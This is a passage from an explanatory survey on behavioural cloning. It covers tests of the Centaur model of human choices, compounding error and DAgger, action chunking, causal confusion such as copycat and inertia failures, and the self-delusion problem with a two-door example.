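Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three experiments that were not in its training data. The first was a new version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place, where a second choice may earn a reward. The pattern of choices indicates whether a person plans ahead or repeats choices that were rewarded. The new version replaced the spaceship story in the training data with one about magic carpets. The second experiment offered three sources of reward, whereas Centaur had trained on similar tasks with two options or more than three. The third used logical reasoning questions modelled on the American law school admission test, a type of problem that the training data left out.

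| Negative log-likelihood | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These results are better evidence than those from the held-back participants, but some of the competing models were easy to beat. Guessing evenly among three options scores 1.10, so the specialised model in the second row barely improved on guessing. If the logic questions had five answers each, as in the real test, guessing evenly would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The new cover story changed the wording but not the decision problem.

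In other tests, Centaur played whole experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices in the text instead of a person's. On a task that measures how people explore two uncertain options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for human participants. On the two-step task, its runs showed the same mixture of planning and repetition as a group of people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduced this mixture, including the less successful strategies, but points out that it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. A match without such a mechanism is to be expected, because the fitting rewards matching people's probabilities however the model arrives at them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues on similar grounds that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition.

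### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Other critics ask whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested the model with either the task description or the record of earlier choices removed. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text described no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, people tend to repeat or alternate their answers, and a model can use this without information about what the answers mean.

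Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made a more drastic change. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round and its result.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

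With only the choices left, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, and it beat them on all four under the other two alterations. Under the third alteration, a model that followed the instructions would have output J every time. Such a model would have predicted the participants badly, because they had worked under the original instructions. Centaur mostly still predicted the participants' actual choices.

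On all four tasks, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so the results don't show that it ignores instructions completely. Liu and Ding suggest that the model may have done better because the original text resembled the training data. They also say that their results do not rule out the general approach. The test without instructions is weaker evidence than the other two, since a sentence such as "You get a tree with level 4 of leafiness" reveals a good deal about the task.

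The tests by Binz and colleagues only partly answer this criticism. In the magic-carpet and three-option tests, Centaur still received each participant's earlier choices, so a model that relied on sequences could also do well. The experiments Centaur played by itself are harder to explain this way, because it had no human choices to continue. But those experiments used ordinary instructions, so they don't show how it would respond to unusual ones. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody had tested the model severely enough, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters make simple changes or give it absurd instructions.

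### Accuracy, success and changed conditions

Krumm's 90%, Maia's share of correct moves and Centaur's 0.44 all measure accuracy on held-out decisions, where a person also made all the earlier choices. As with the commuter's wide bend, this accuracy does not guarantee that a policy will succeed when it acts. Pan and colleagues found that regression, flow and their two-pass policy had the same error on held-out demonstrations, but their success rates differed considerably on the most precise tasks. They attribute the difference to the better policies still producing plausible actions in unfamiliar situations, which held-out demonstrations seldom contain. Researchers can only see how a policy handles such situations by letting it act, as Binz and colleagues did when they had Centaur play whole experiments.

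Accuracy under changed conditions has to be tested separately, by changing what people respond to and comparing the policy's predictions with what they then do. The magic-carpet test did this for a new story. Liu and Ding changed the text to order Centaur to output J, but they compared it with people who had never received that order, so their test measures whether Centaur responds to an instruction, not whether it can predict people who follow one. For the commuter, a test under changed conditions would have to include mornings when the bridge is closed.

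## Why do small errors grow when a cloned policy acts?

A policy that picks the wrong action once in a thousand decisions looks nearly perfect on held-back recordings. But when it drives the commuter's usual route, one mistake can lead to others, as with the wide bend, even if the bridge is open, the road is dry and the destination is unchanged. The damage depends on how easily the car gets back on course, and researchers have derived quite different limits on the damage from different assumptions.

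### The quadratic argument

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard analysis in 2010. They assumed a fixed set of possible actions, such as left, right and straight on, and a policy that errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first error, so every later step is bad too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write this out as a sum. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and H − t + 1 steps are then bad, counting the error itself. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

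Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹

The factors (1 − ε) are at most 1, so the sum is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2. The sum grows roughly as εH² until it approaches H, which it cannot exceed.

For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the sum is about 4.9 bad steps. If someone corrected every error immediately, each of the 100 steps would be bad with probability 0.001, and the expected number of bad steps would be 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the expected number to 18.8 without correction, but only to 0.2 with it. If the policy chooses a steering angle ten times a second, the commuter's horizon is 12,000 decisions. On average, the policy then makes its first error after 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, and about 11,000 of the 12,000 decisions are bad.

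Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the cost does grow this fast. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example uses an artificial policy that errs at a chosen rate. Behavioural cloning would solve the same example perfectly after a single demonstration. The argument shows how large the cost can get at a given error rate, but not how many demonstrations are needed to make that rate small.

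### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the demonstrator's advice in the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action she would take in each of those states.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the policy again.
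5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy, and repeat until it performs well enough.

If the program takes a bend too wide, the commuter says how she would steer from there, and her answer becomes a training example. ALVINN's shifted images supplied similar examples, but a formula rather than a driver determined the correct steering.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much reward a single mistake can lose. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define μ as the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate ε in the states it reaches itself makes εH errors on average in a run of H steps, so it loses at most μεH. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and μ = 3, that is 0.3. In terms of data, the loss is at most about μH log|Π|/n, where n is the number of runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies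 the algorithm chooses from.

The loss therefore grows in proportion to H if mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a wrong turn in a grid of streets might add two minutes to a drive. But μ is a maximum over all states and actions, so a single place where a wrong turn leads into a river can make μ as large as H, and the guarantee is then quadratic in H again.

DAgger also requires much more from the demonstrator than cloning does. She has to remain available throughout training and judge situations she would not have got into herself. The unfinished policy also has to act during training, which is dangerous in traffic. Foster and colleagues note that this kind of access is often expensive or impossible, and that learning from fixed recordings is still more common.

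### How many demonstrations a long task needs

Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite number of states, |S|, where learning about one state gives no information about any other. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. After N recorded runs, a cloned policy can go wrong only in states that the recordings missed, and its average error rate is at most about |S|/N. For a task of H steps, the quadratic argument then gives an expected loss of about |S|H²/N, so a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same expected loss.

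They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator while acting, as DAgger does. In a state it has never visited, a learner has no information about the right action or where any action leads. For the proof, they construct a problem in which a wrong guess in such a state spoils the rest of the run. But if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner has an exact model of how actions change the state, the loss can fall to about |S|H√H/N.

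Real learners can usually generalise between states. A neural network, for instance, uses the same weights at every junction. Foster and colleagues analysed this case, assuming that the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates in Π. They trained with the *log loss*, which is the negative of the cloning objective Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The older analysis bounded the average error rate per step by about log|Π|/n, then multiplied by H, because an error could occur at any step, and by R, the range of the total reward for a run. Foster and colleagues analysed whole runs instead, since minimising the log loss also fits the distribution of entire runs. They show that for a deterministic demonstrator, the expected loss of reward is at most about R log|Π|/n. The factor H disappears because log|Π|/n now bounds, up to a constant, the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in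 the run.

If Π contains a million policies, log|Π| is 13.8. With 1,400 recorded drives, the chance of leaving the commuter's route somewhere along the way would be around 1%, up to that constant, whether the route had 12 junctions or 1,200. If the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, the expected loss doesn't depend on the horizon either, but if every step earns up to 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H.

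The result is weaker if the demonstrator's choices are partly random. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives the corresponding bound for rewards at every step as H√(log|Π|/n), so a task that is twice as long still needs four times as many demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the runs. With rewards scaled so that length alone made no difference, the clones did no worse on long runs than on short ones. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a network could probably represent more easily than a person's behaviour. Foster and colleagues still expect that cloning is unstable in some practical settings and that querying the demonstrator helps there. They consider existing theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when this happens.

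One possible reason is that demonstrators make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that noise replaces the demonstrator's intended action with probability η at each step, and that the policy should do as well as the demonstrator would without noise. For runs of H steps, the number of recordings that cloning needs can then grow as 1/(1 − η)ᴴ. With η at 5% and H at 100, that is a factor of about 170. Only about 0.6% of the recorded runs would contain no replaced action, so the recordings would seldom show the later stages of a clean run. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy demonstrator what to do in the states the policy reaches, the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with H. This comparison assumes the learner is told how the noise behaves, which is rarely realistic.

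### Why continuous actions can be worse

A policy's steering angle almost never matches the driver's exactly. If the driver steers 3.00 degrees and the policy steers 3.01, a right-or-wrong score counts this as an error, so ε is close to 1 at every step. The bounds above then guarantee nothing, although the policy may drive well. The size of each error matters, as does whether it grows or shrinks over later steps.

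Suppose the policy adds a fresh error of 1 mm at every step, and that an existing deviation from the path is multiplied by a factor c before the next step. The deviation follows the rule

next deviation = c × present deviation + 1 mm

| c | Deviation after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 138 m |

The factor c depends on both the car and how the policy reacts to being off the path. A careful driver almost never leaves the path, so her recordings contain little information about how to react when off it. Two policies can therefore match her equally well on the recorded states, even though one reduces deviations and the other magnifies them.

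Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen even in a system with stable dynamics, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In the problems they construct, the system is stable both without control and under the demonstrator's control, and her policy is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings has an error when it acts that is exponentially larger, as H grows, than the lowest achievable error on the demonstrator's states.

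The proof uses two systems that the recordings do not distinguish well enough. A correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but would not reproduce the demonstrations. The result therefore applies to any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

In a simulation of one such system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that cloning with squared error performed very badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing several actions at a time improved it further. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, so both eventually did better than every learned policy.

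Some systems are unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand. For some problems of this kind, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in errors if it learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning keeps the growth small if the demonstrations are smooth, keep the system stable, and are sufficiently spread out around the usual path.

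### Why the results are compatible

| | Actions | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Bagnell | Discrete | Fixed error rate, no recovery | H² |
| DAgger | Discrete | Demonstrator answers queries, one error costs at most μ | μH |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Discrete | Unrelated states | H² |
| Foster and colleagues | Discrete | Same parameters at every step, deterministic demonstrator among the candidates | None if total reward is capped, otherwise H |
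| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Smooth policy, recordings only | Exponential in the worst case |

Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for every step, so the learner has more to learn as the number of steps, H, increases. This makes log|Π| grow with H in the bound by Foster and colleagues, so that bound also grows quadratically. The slower growth that Foster and colleagues found depends on the policy sharing what it learns between steps.

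That result also requires the policy to have a good chance of reproducing the demonstrator's actions exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is impossible in general for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proposes connecting the two cases by rounding continuous actions to a finite set of values while controlling the rounding error. The exponential result is for the worst case, and a particular robot's dynamics and recordings may keep its errors small.

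### Executing several actions at once

In *action chunking*, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before using a new observation. Almost all recent large robot policies do this. Chunking often raises success rates considerably, even though the robot can't react to a slip until it uses a new observation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use stability to explain why errors grow less when a policy carries out a chunk of several actions between observations. A policy that reacts badly to deviations can magnify them at every step. If the system is stable without control, a deviation shrinks while the policy carries out a chunk without reacting. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error in use is at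 most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states, however long the policy runs. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of constants that describe the system. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in some model of the dynamics, though the model need not be accurate.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only outputs target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task also used by Pan and colleagues. The demonstrator was a trained policy that based its actions on the full current state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, whereas predicting longer sequences without executing them made little lasting difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller,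 chunking severely harmed performance.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend having a computer add a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before it takes effect. The log stores the action she intended, so it shows how she responds to being pushed off course. Pomerleau had rejected deliberate swerving partly because ALVINN would learn to swerve too. Recording the intended action avoids that problem, but swerving would still endanger other traffic.

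Random noise suits this because it disturbs the system through the actions, just as a policy's errors do. Errors grow fastest in the directions in which the system is most easily disturbed, and noise also makes the recordings most varied in those directions. Some runs should be free of noise, because otherwise the recordings drift away from the path the policy should follow. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an equal mixture of clean and noisy runs, the error in use is at most proportional to H times the training error, assuming that the dynamics and policies are smooth and that the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances.

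In their simulated experiments, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise to the learned policy's errors, and it needed only one round of recording. As before, the demonstrators were trained policies. Storing the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and they would probably also be undesirable for people doing delicate work such as surgery or threading a needle.

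### Is compounding error the reason chunking helps?

Two groups tested this in August 2026. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that long chunks mainly make up for the policy's short memory. People often act on what happened earlier. If a person pauses for ten steps before lifting an object, a policy that receives only the last two images has no record of how long it has been waiting, and may wait forever. A chunk that covers the whole pause avoids the problem. (The next section discusses missing information more generally.)

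Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. Policies trained on human demonstrations worked best when they executed an intermediate number. When the demonstrations came from programs that used only information the policy also received, executing one action was best or close to best in every task.

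People and programs differ in other ways too, so Zeng and colleagues added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the program for the table leg. With these additions, longer chunks again had an advantage.

They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations from the program without memory, executing four actions at a time (a chunk length of four) was best, as one would expect if errors were compounding. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length was close to one and hardly changed. They also ran three rounds of a semi-automated variant of DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. A person marked the moment to intervene in each failed run, and the policy then trained further on an expert correction starting from that moment. For policies trained on the program with memory, this did not noticeably change the best chunk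 length, and the robot still repeated its alignment movements.

When the policies received longer histories, the benefit of long chunks disappeared. On 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, the best policy with 12 to 20 past images executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best policy with two images executed six and reached 90.6%. Physical robots showed a similar pattern:

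| | 2 images, 8 actions | 8 images, 2 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensing a single pill | 75% | 90% |
| Sliding paper into a small bag | 80% | 85% |

Each of these figures comes from only 20 trials, so the differences are uncertain, and the direct tests of compounding error cover only one simulated task. Still, the experiments give good evidence that memory matters more than compounding error once there are several hundred demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues found otherwise because they trained on few demonstrations, or because their demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and they discarded the failed attempts.

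Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give compounding error a larger role but reject the common explanation that chunking reduces it by leaving fewer decisions in which to go wrong. To test that explanation, they built *delayed* policies, which make a new decision at every step, as an ordinary policy does, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates in per cent on a group of 90 LIBERO tasks and on two harder tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

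| | One action, current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Delaying the observation was enough to match chunking on LIBERO, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an earlier observation usually contains less accumulated error and is therefore more like the recordings. In their theoretical model, the error can grow by a factor of 2ᴴ when the policy uses the current observation. A chunk and a delay of k steps have the same limit, about (k + 1) raised to the power H/k. With H = 100 and k = 10, the two factors are roughly 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰, though these aren't predictions of how a real robot will behave.

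On Tool-Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain, and choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from learning to predict each action from observations of many ages, much as averaging several imperfect forecasts can improve on any one of them.

Both groups found that people act on earlier events in ways that a policy with little memory can't copy. They disagree on whether to give the policy a long history. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history typically perform very poorly, and attribute this to the amount of data such policies need. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more, which may explain the disagreement. Even in Zeng and colleagues' physical tasks, a history of 12 images worked less well than one of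 8.

### When the problem is severe

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learned policy will reach.

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent her policy. Enough recordings then bring the error rate close to zero, and there is little left to compound.
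- In the middle regime, it can't represent her policy exactly, but the recordings include at least some examples of every kind of state that the learned policy reaches. A simulator can show which states those are, and training can give them more weight without further help from her.
- In the hard regime, the learner can't represent her policy, and the learned policy also reaches states that she never visited. The quadratic growth is then a real danger, and the learner needs her advice in those states.

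Spencer and colleagues found that common benchmarks were in the easy regime and that plain cloning did very well on them. Foster and colleagues also assume this regime in their bound. The commuter's program may not be in it, since she responds to ice and radio reports that the camera doesn't capture. In that case, some error remains no matter how many mornings she records, and if she never takes a bend too wide, the recordings don't show how to recover. Even in the easy regime, a very small error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed with systems they constructed.

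Eliminating compounding error would keep the car on the route the commuter drove in the recordings. But the program would still turn left into Mill Road on the morning the bridge is closed.

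## Why do cloned policies rely on cues that fail elsewhere?

The cloning objective rewards a network for using any input that helps it predict the demonstrator's action, whether or not that input caused the action. The red awning and ALVINN's ditch helped with prediction only because they happened to be in the right places during the demonstrations. A cue can even be a result of the action.

Such cues also work on held-back recordings, because the same demonstrator made them. They fail when the correlation breaks, which can happen because the surroundings change or simply because the policy takes over the driving. The second case is harder to notice because everything outside the car looks the same.

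### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, but the dashboard is visible in the first network's images and blacked out in the second's. If the driver brakes for three seconds at a time and the recordings contain ten decisions a second, the light is already on for 29 of every 30 braking decisions. The first network can therefore predict all but the first braking decision of each stop from the light alone. But when this network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second network has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

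De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, now usually called causal confusion. Its typical symptom is that a policy performs worse when it receives more information.

They tested this on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and three Atari games. Some policies received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The others received the ordinary screen in the games, and random noise in place of the previous action in the first two tasks. All the policies had very low error on held-back demonstrations. The rewards of policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the policy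 with the extra number predicted held-back actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tests. As evidence that it also occurs naturally, de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. It compared policies that did and did not receive a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
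| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

### Copying the previous action

Past positions are useful for driving, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the previous action as the most common misleading cue. It misleads the learner when the demonstrator's actions seldom change from one moment to the next and the learner can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera images are often enough to infer it.

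Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for a minute and then accelerates for a minute. At ten decisions a second, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 1,199 of the 1,200 decisions right. When the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action instead, so after braking at a red light it keeps braking when the light turns green.

Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated robots. They gave the policies two successive sets of joint positions instead of the robots' speeds, and trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators'. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error for the clones was about an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Clones with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward, and some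 clones controlling a running robot never got it moving.

Even so, the second observation helped in five of the six tasks. For a walking robot, it raised the average reward from 363 to 592, still far below the demonstrator's 2,428. Adding past observations can therefore improve a policy even when its tendency to copy loses much of the benefit.

Their remedy keeps the history but removes the information that is useful only for copying the previous action. One network converts the observations into features, and a second converts the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Because the previous action and the correct next action are often the same, removing all information about the previous one would also remove information needed to choose the next. The adversary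 therefore also receives the correct next action, so the features need to lose only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

Combined with a general limit on the information in the features, this raised the walking robot's reward to 1,296 and Hopper's from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the demonstrator. The humanoid robot earned only 671, compared with 4,963 for the demonstrator. Without the general limit, Hopper earned 683, more than twice as much as the plain clone, even though its prediction error on test recordings was about ten times as large. Choosing the policy with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that earned less. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant when the policies worked from images.

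### Cars that stop and do not start again

A policy can develop a similar habit even when its input includes no history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left". The demonstrator was a program with access to the exact map and the positions of all cars and pedestrians.

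In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary at the next moment, for example at a red light. Zero speed is therefore an excellent predictor of not accelerating. But the policy's own braking also brings the speed to zero, and if the policy relies on that cue, the car stays stopped after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

They measured it on a new benchmark called NoCrash, in which a car has to complete 25 routes within a time limit and without a collision. The training recordings all came from one town in four kinds of weather, and some tests used a second town, two other kinds of weather, or both. The table compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of recordings. The figures are percentages of runs in a town without other traffic, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

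| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same town and weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| New weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town and new weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

In regular traffic, timeouts in the new town and new weather rose from 6% to 28% with more data. The increase was large only when both the town and the weather were new, and a car can run out of time for reasons other than standing still. Training is also erratic. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one crashed more and the other stopped more. Better evidence comes from a separate count of runs in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. Averaged over four training runs, this failure also became more common with more data.

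Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so recordings grow more slowly in variety than in quantity. Pomerleau had earlier made much the same point about bridges, which are too rare to stop a network from relying on roadside grass.

As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. Some cars still failed to restart. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

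### Finding the real causes

A closer study of the recordings may not show which inputs are misleading. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, where two inputs caused the demonstrator's action and the third, the previous action, did not. They measured how much information each input provided about the current action. The previous action provided 0.65 bits, between the 0.38 and 0.71 bits provided by the two real causes.

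A standard statistical test measures how much information an input adds about the action once the preceding state and action are known. Each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, because the preceding state and action almost completely determine the present state. The test would therefore rule out all three inputs as causes of the action.

The alternative is to intervene, which means changing something and observing the result. De Haan and colleagues did this in two stages:

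1. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. During training, a random mask switched some inputs off, and the network also received the mask. With n inputs, the network contains 2ⁿ candidate policies.
2. They searched for the best mask. In one version, the candidates acted and the search compared their total rewards. In the other, the demonstrator gave the correct action in situations where the candidates disagreed most. A simple linear model estimated how much each input helped, so the search did not have to try every mask.

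This method found the correct inputs on MountainCar and Hopper, and needed only tens of runs to compare rewards. DAgger, the method from the previous section in which the demonstrator corrects the policy's own runs, needed hundreds of answers from the demonstrator on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to achieve similar rewards. Another method, which runs the policy and trains it until its runs resemble the demonstrations, was not impaired by the extra input on Hopper but needed about 1,500 runs.

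The masks only work if the real and misleading cues are in separate inputs. A camera image doesn't separate them, so for the Atari games another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Asking the demonstrator was ineffective in the games, and comparing rewards requires a reward, which cloning was supposed to do without. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues avoid both methods in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) by varying the starting state of runs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influenced the demonstrator. They applied it to two simple systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a jointed arm.

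### Two doors

In the examples so far, the learner received the right cue but used another. Sometimes it doesn't receive the right cue, as when only the commuter hears a traffic report on the radio. A policy might still infer what she knew from its history. This is difficult because that history contains the policy's own actions, which it chose without knowing what she knew.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A version of the example with doors shows how the mistake can grow.

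Suppose that each morning one of two doors is unlocked, with equal probability. The demonstrator knows which one. She pushes the unlocked door 95% of the time and the locked one by mistake 5% of the time. The unlocked door sticks, so it opens on only 40% of pushes. The locked door never opens. The recordings show which door she pushed and whether it opened, but not which door was unlocked.

If she pushes the left door and it stays shut, both the push and the result are evidence about which door is unlocked. She is 19 times as likely to push a door when it is the unlocked one, so the push multiplies the odds in favour of the left door by 19. An unlocked door stays shut on 60% of pushes and a locked one on 100%, so the result multiplies the odds by 0.6. Together, they multiply the odds by 11.4. After three failed pushes, the odds are about 1,480 to 1 that the left door is unlocked but sticking,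 so she will probably push it again. A perfectly fitted clone with access to the history would correctly predict this.

Now the clone has to choose a door itself. It has no information at first, so it picks one at random, say the left. The network then treats this push as if the demonstrator had made it, even though a random push is not evidence of anything.

| Failed pushes on the left door | Probability that it is unlocked, counting the pushes as evidence | Correct probability |
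| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 17.8% |

Each time the left door fails to open, the clone should become less confident that it is the unlocked door, but it becomes more confident. On about half of all mornings, the clone tries the locked door first and then mostly keeps pushing it.

If θ is the hidden context (here, which door is unlocked), a the action and o its result, the clone in effect calculates

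P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the clone updates its beliefs about θ after its own action a, it should leave out the factor P(a | θ), because it chose a without knowing θ. It should treat a as an intervention and learn only from the result. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the clone's own action as evidence about θ a self-delusion.

Whether the mistake is serious depends on the probabilities. If the unlocked door opened on 95% of pushes, a failure would multiply the odds by 0.05, slightly more than cancelling the factor of 19, and the clone would eventually switch. It would also switch if the demonstrator chose the wrong door more than 37.5% of the time, because a push would then be weaker evidence.

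Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar choice with five options. The demonstrator picked the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best option paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Even an unrewarded choice therefore doubles the odds that the chosen option is the best one, relative to each of the others. In three runs of 20 rounds, a policy that counted its own choices as evidence settled on the best option once and on a wrong one twice. A policy that did not count them mostly chose the best option by the end of all three runs. These results agree with the calculation, though three runs are only an illustration.

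They argue that language models can make the same mistake by treating their own earlier text as evidence about the person they are talking to or the situation. In their imagined example, a fast-food assistant keeps returning to its first, wrong answer about the menu after a customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the observations clearly reveal the hidden context, which they think is true in many domains.

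More recordings would not help with the doors, because the clone already predicts the demonstrator as well as possible from that history. Ortega and colleagues let the learner act for itself during training, while a demonstrator who knows the context indicates what she would do next. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose, because it is needed even when the policy has no fitting error to compound. Ortega and colleagues describe learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden context.

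### When history is enough

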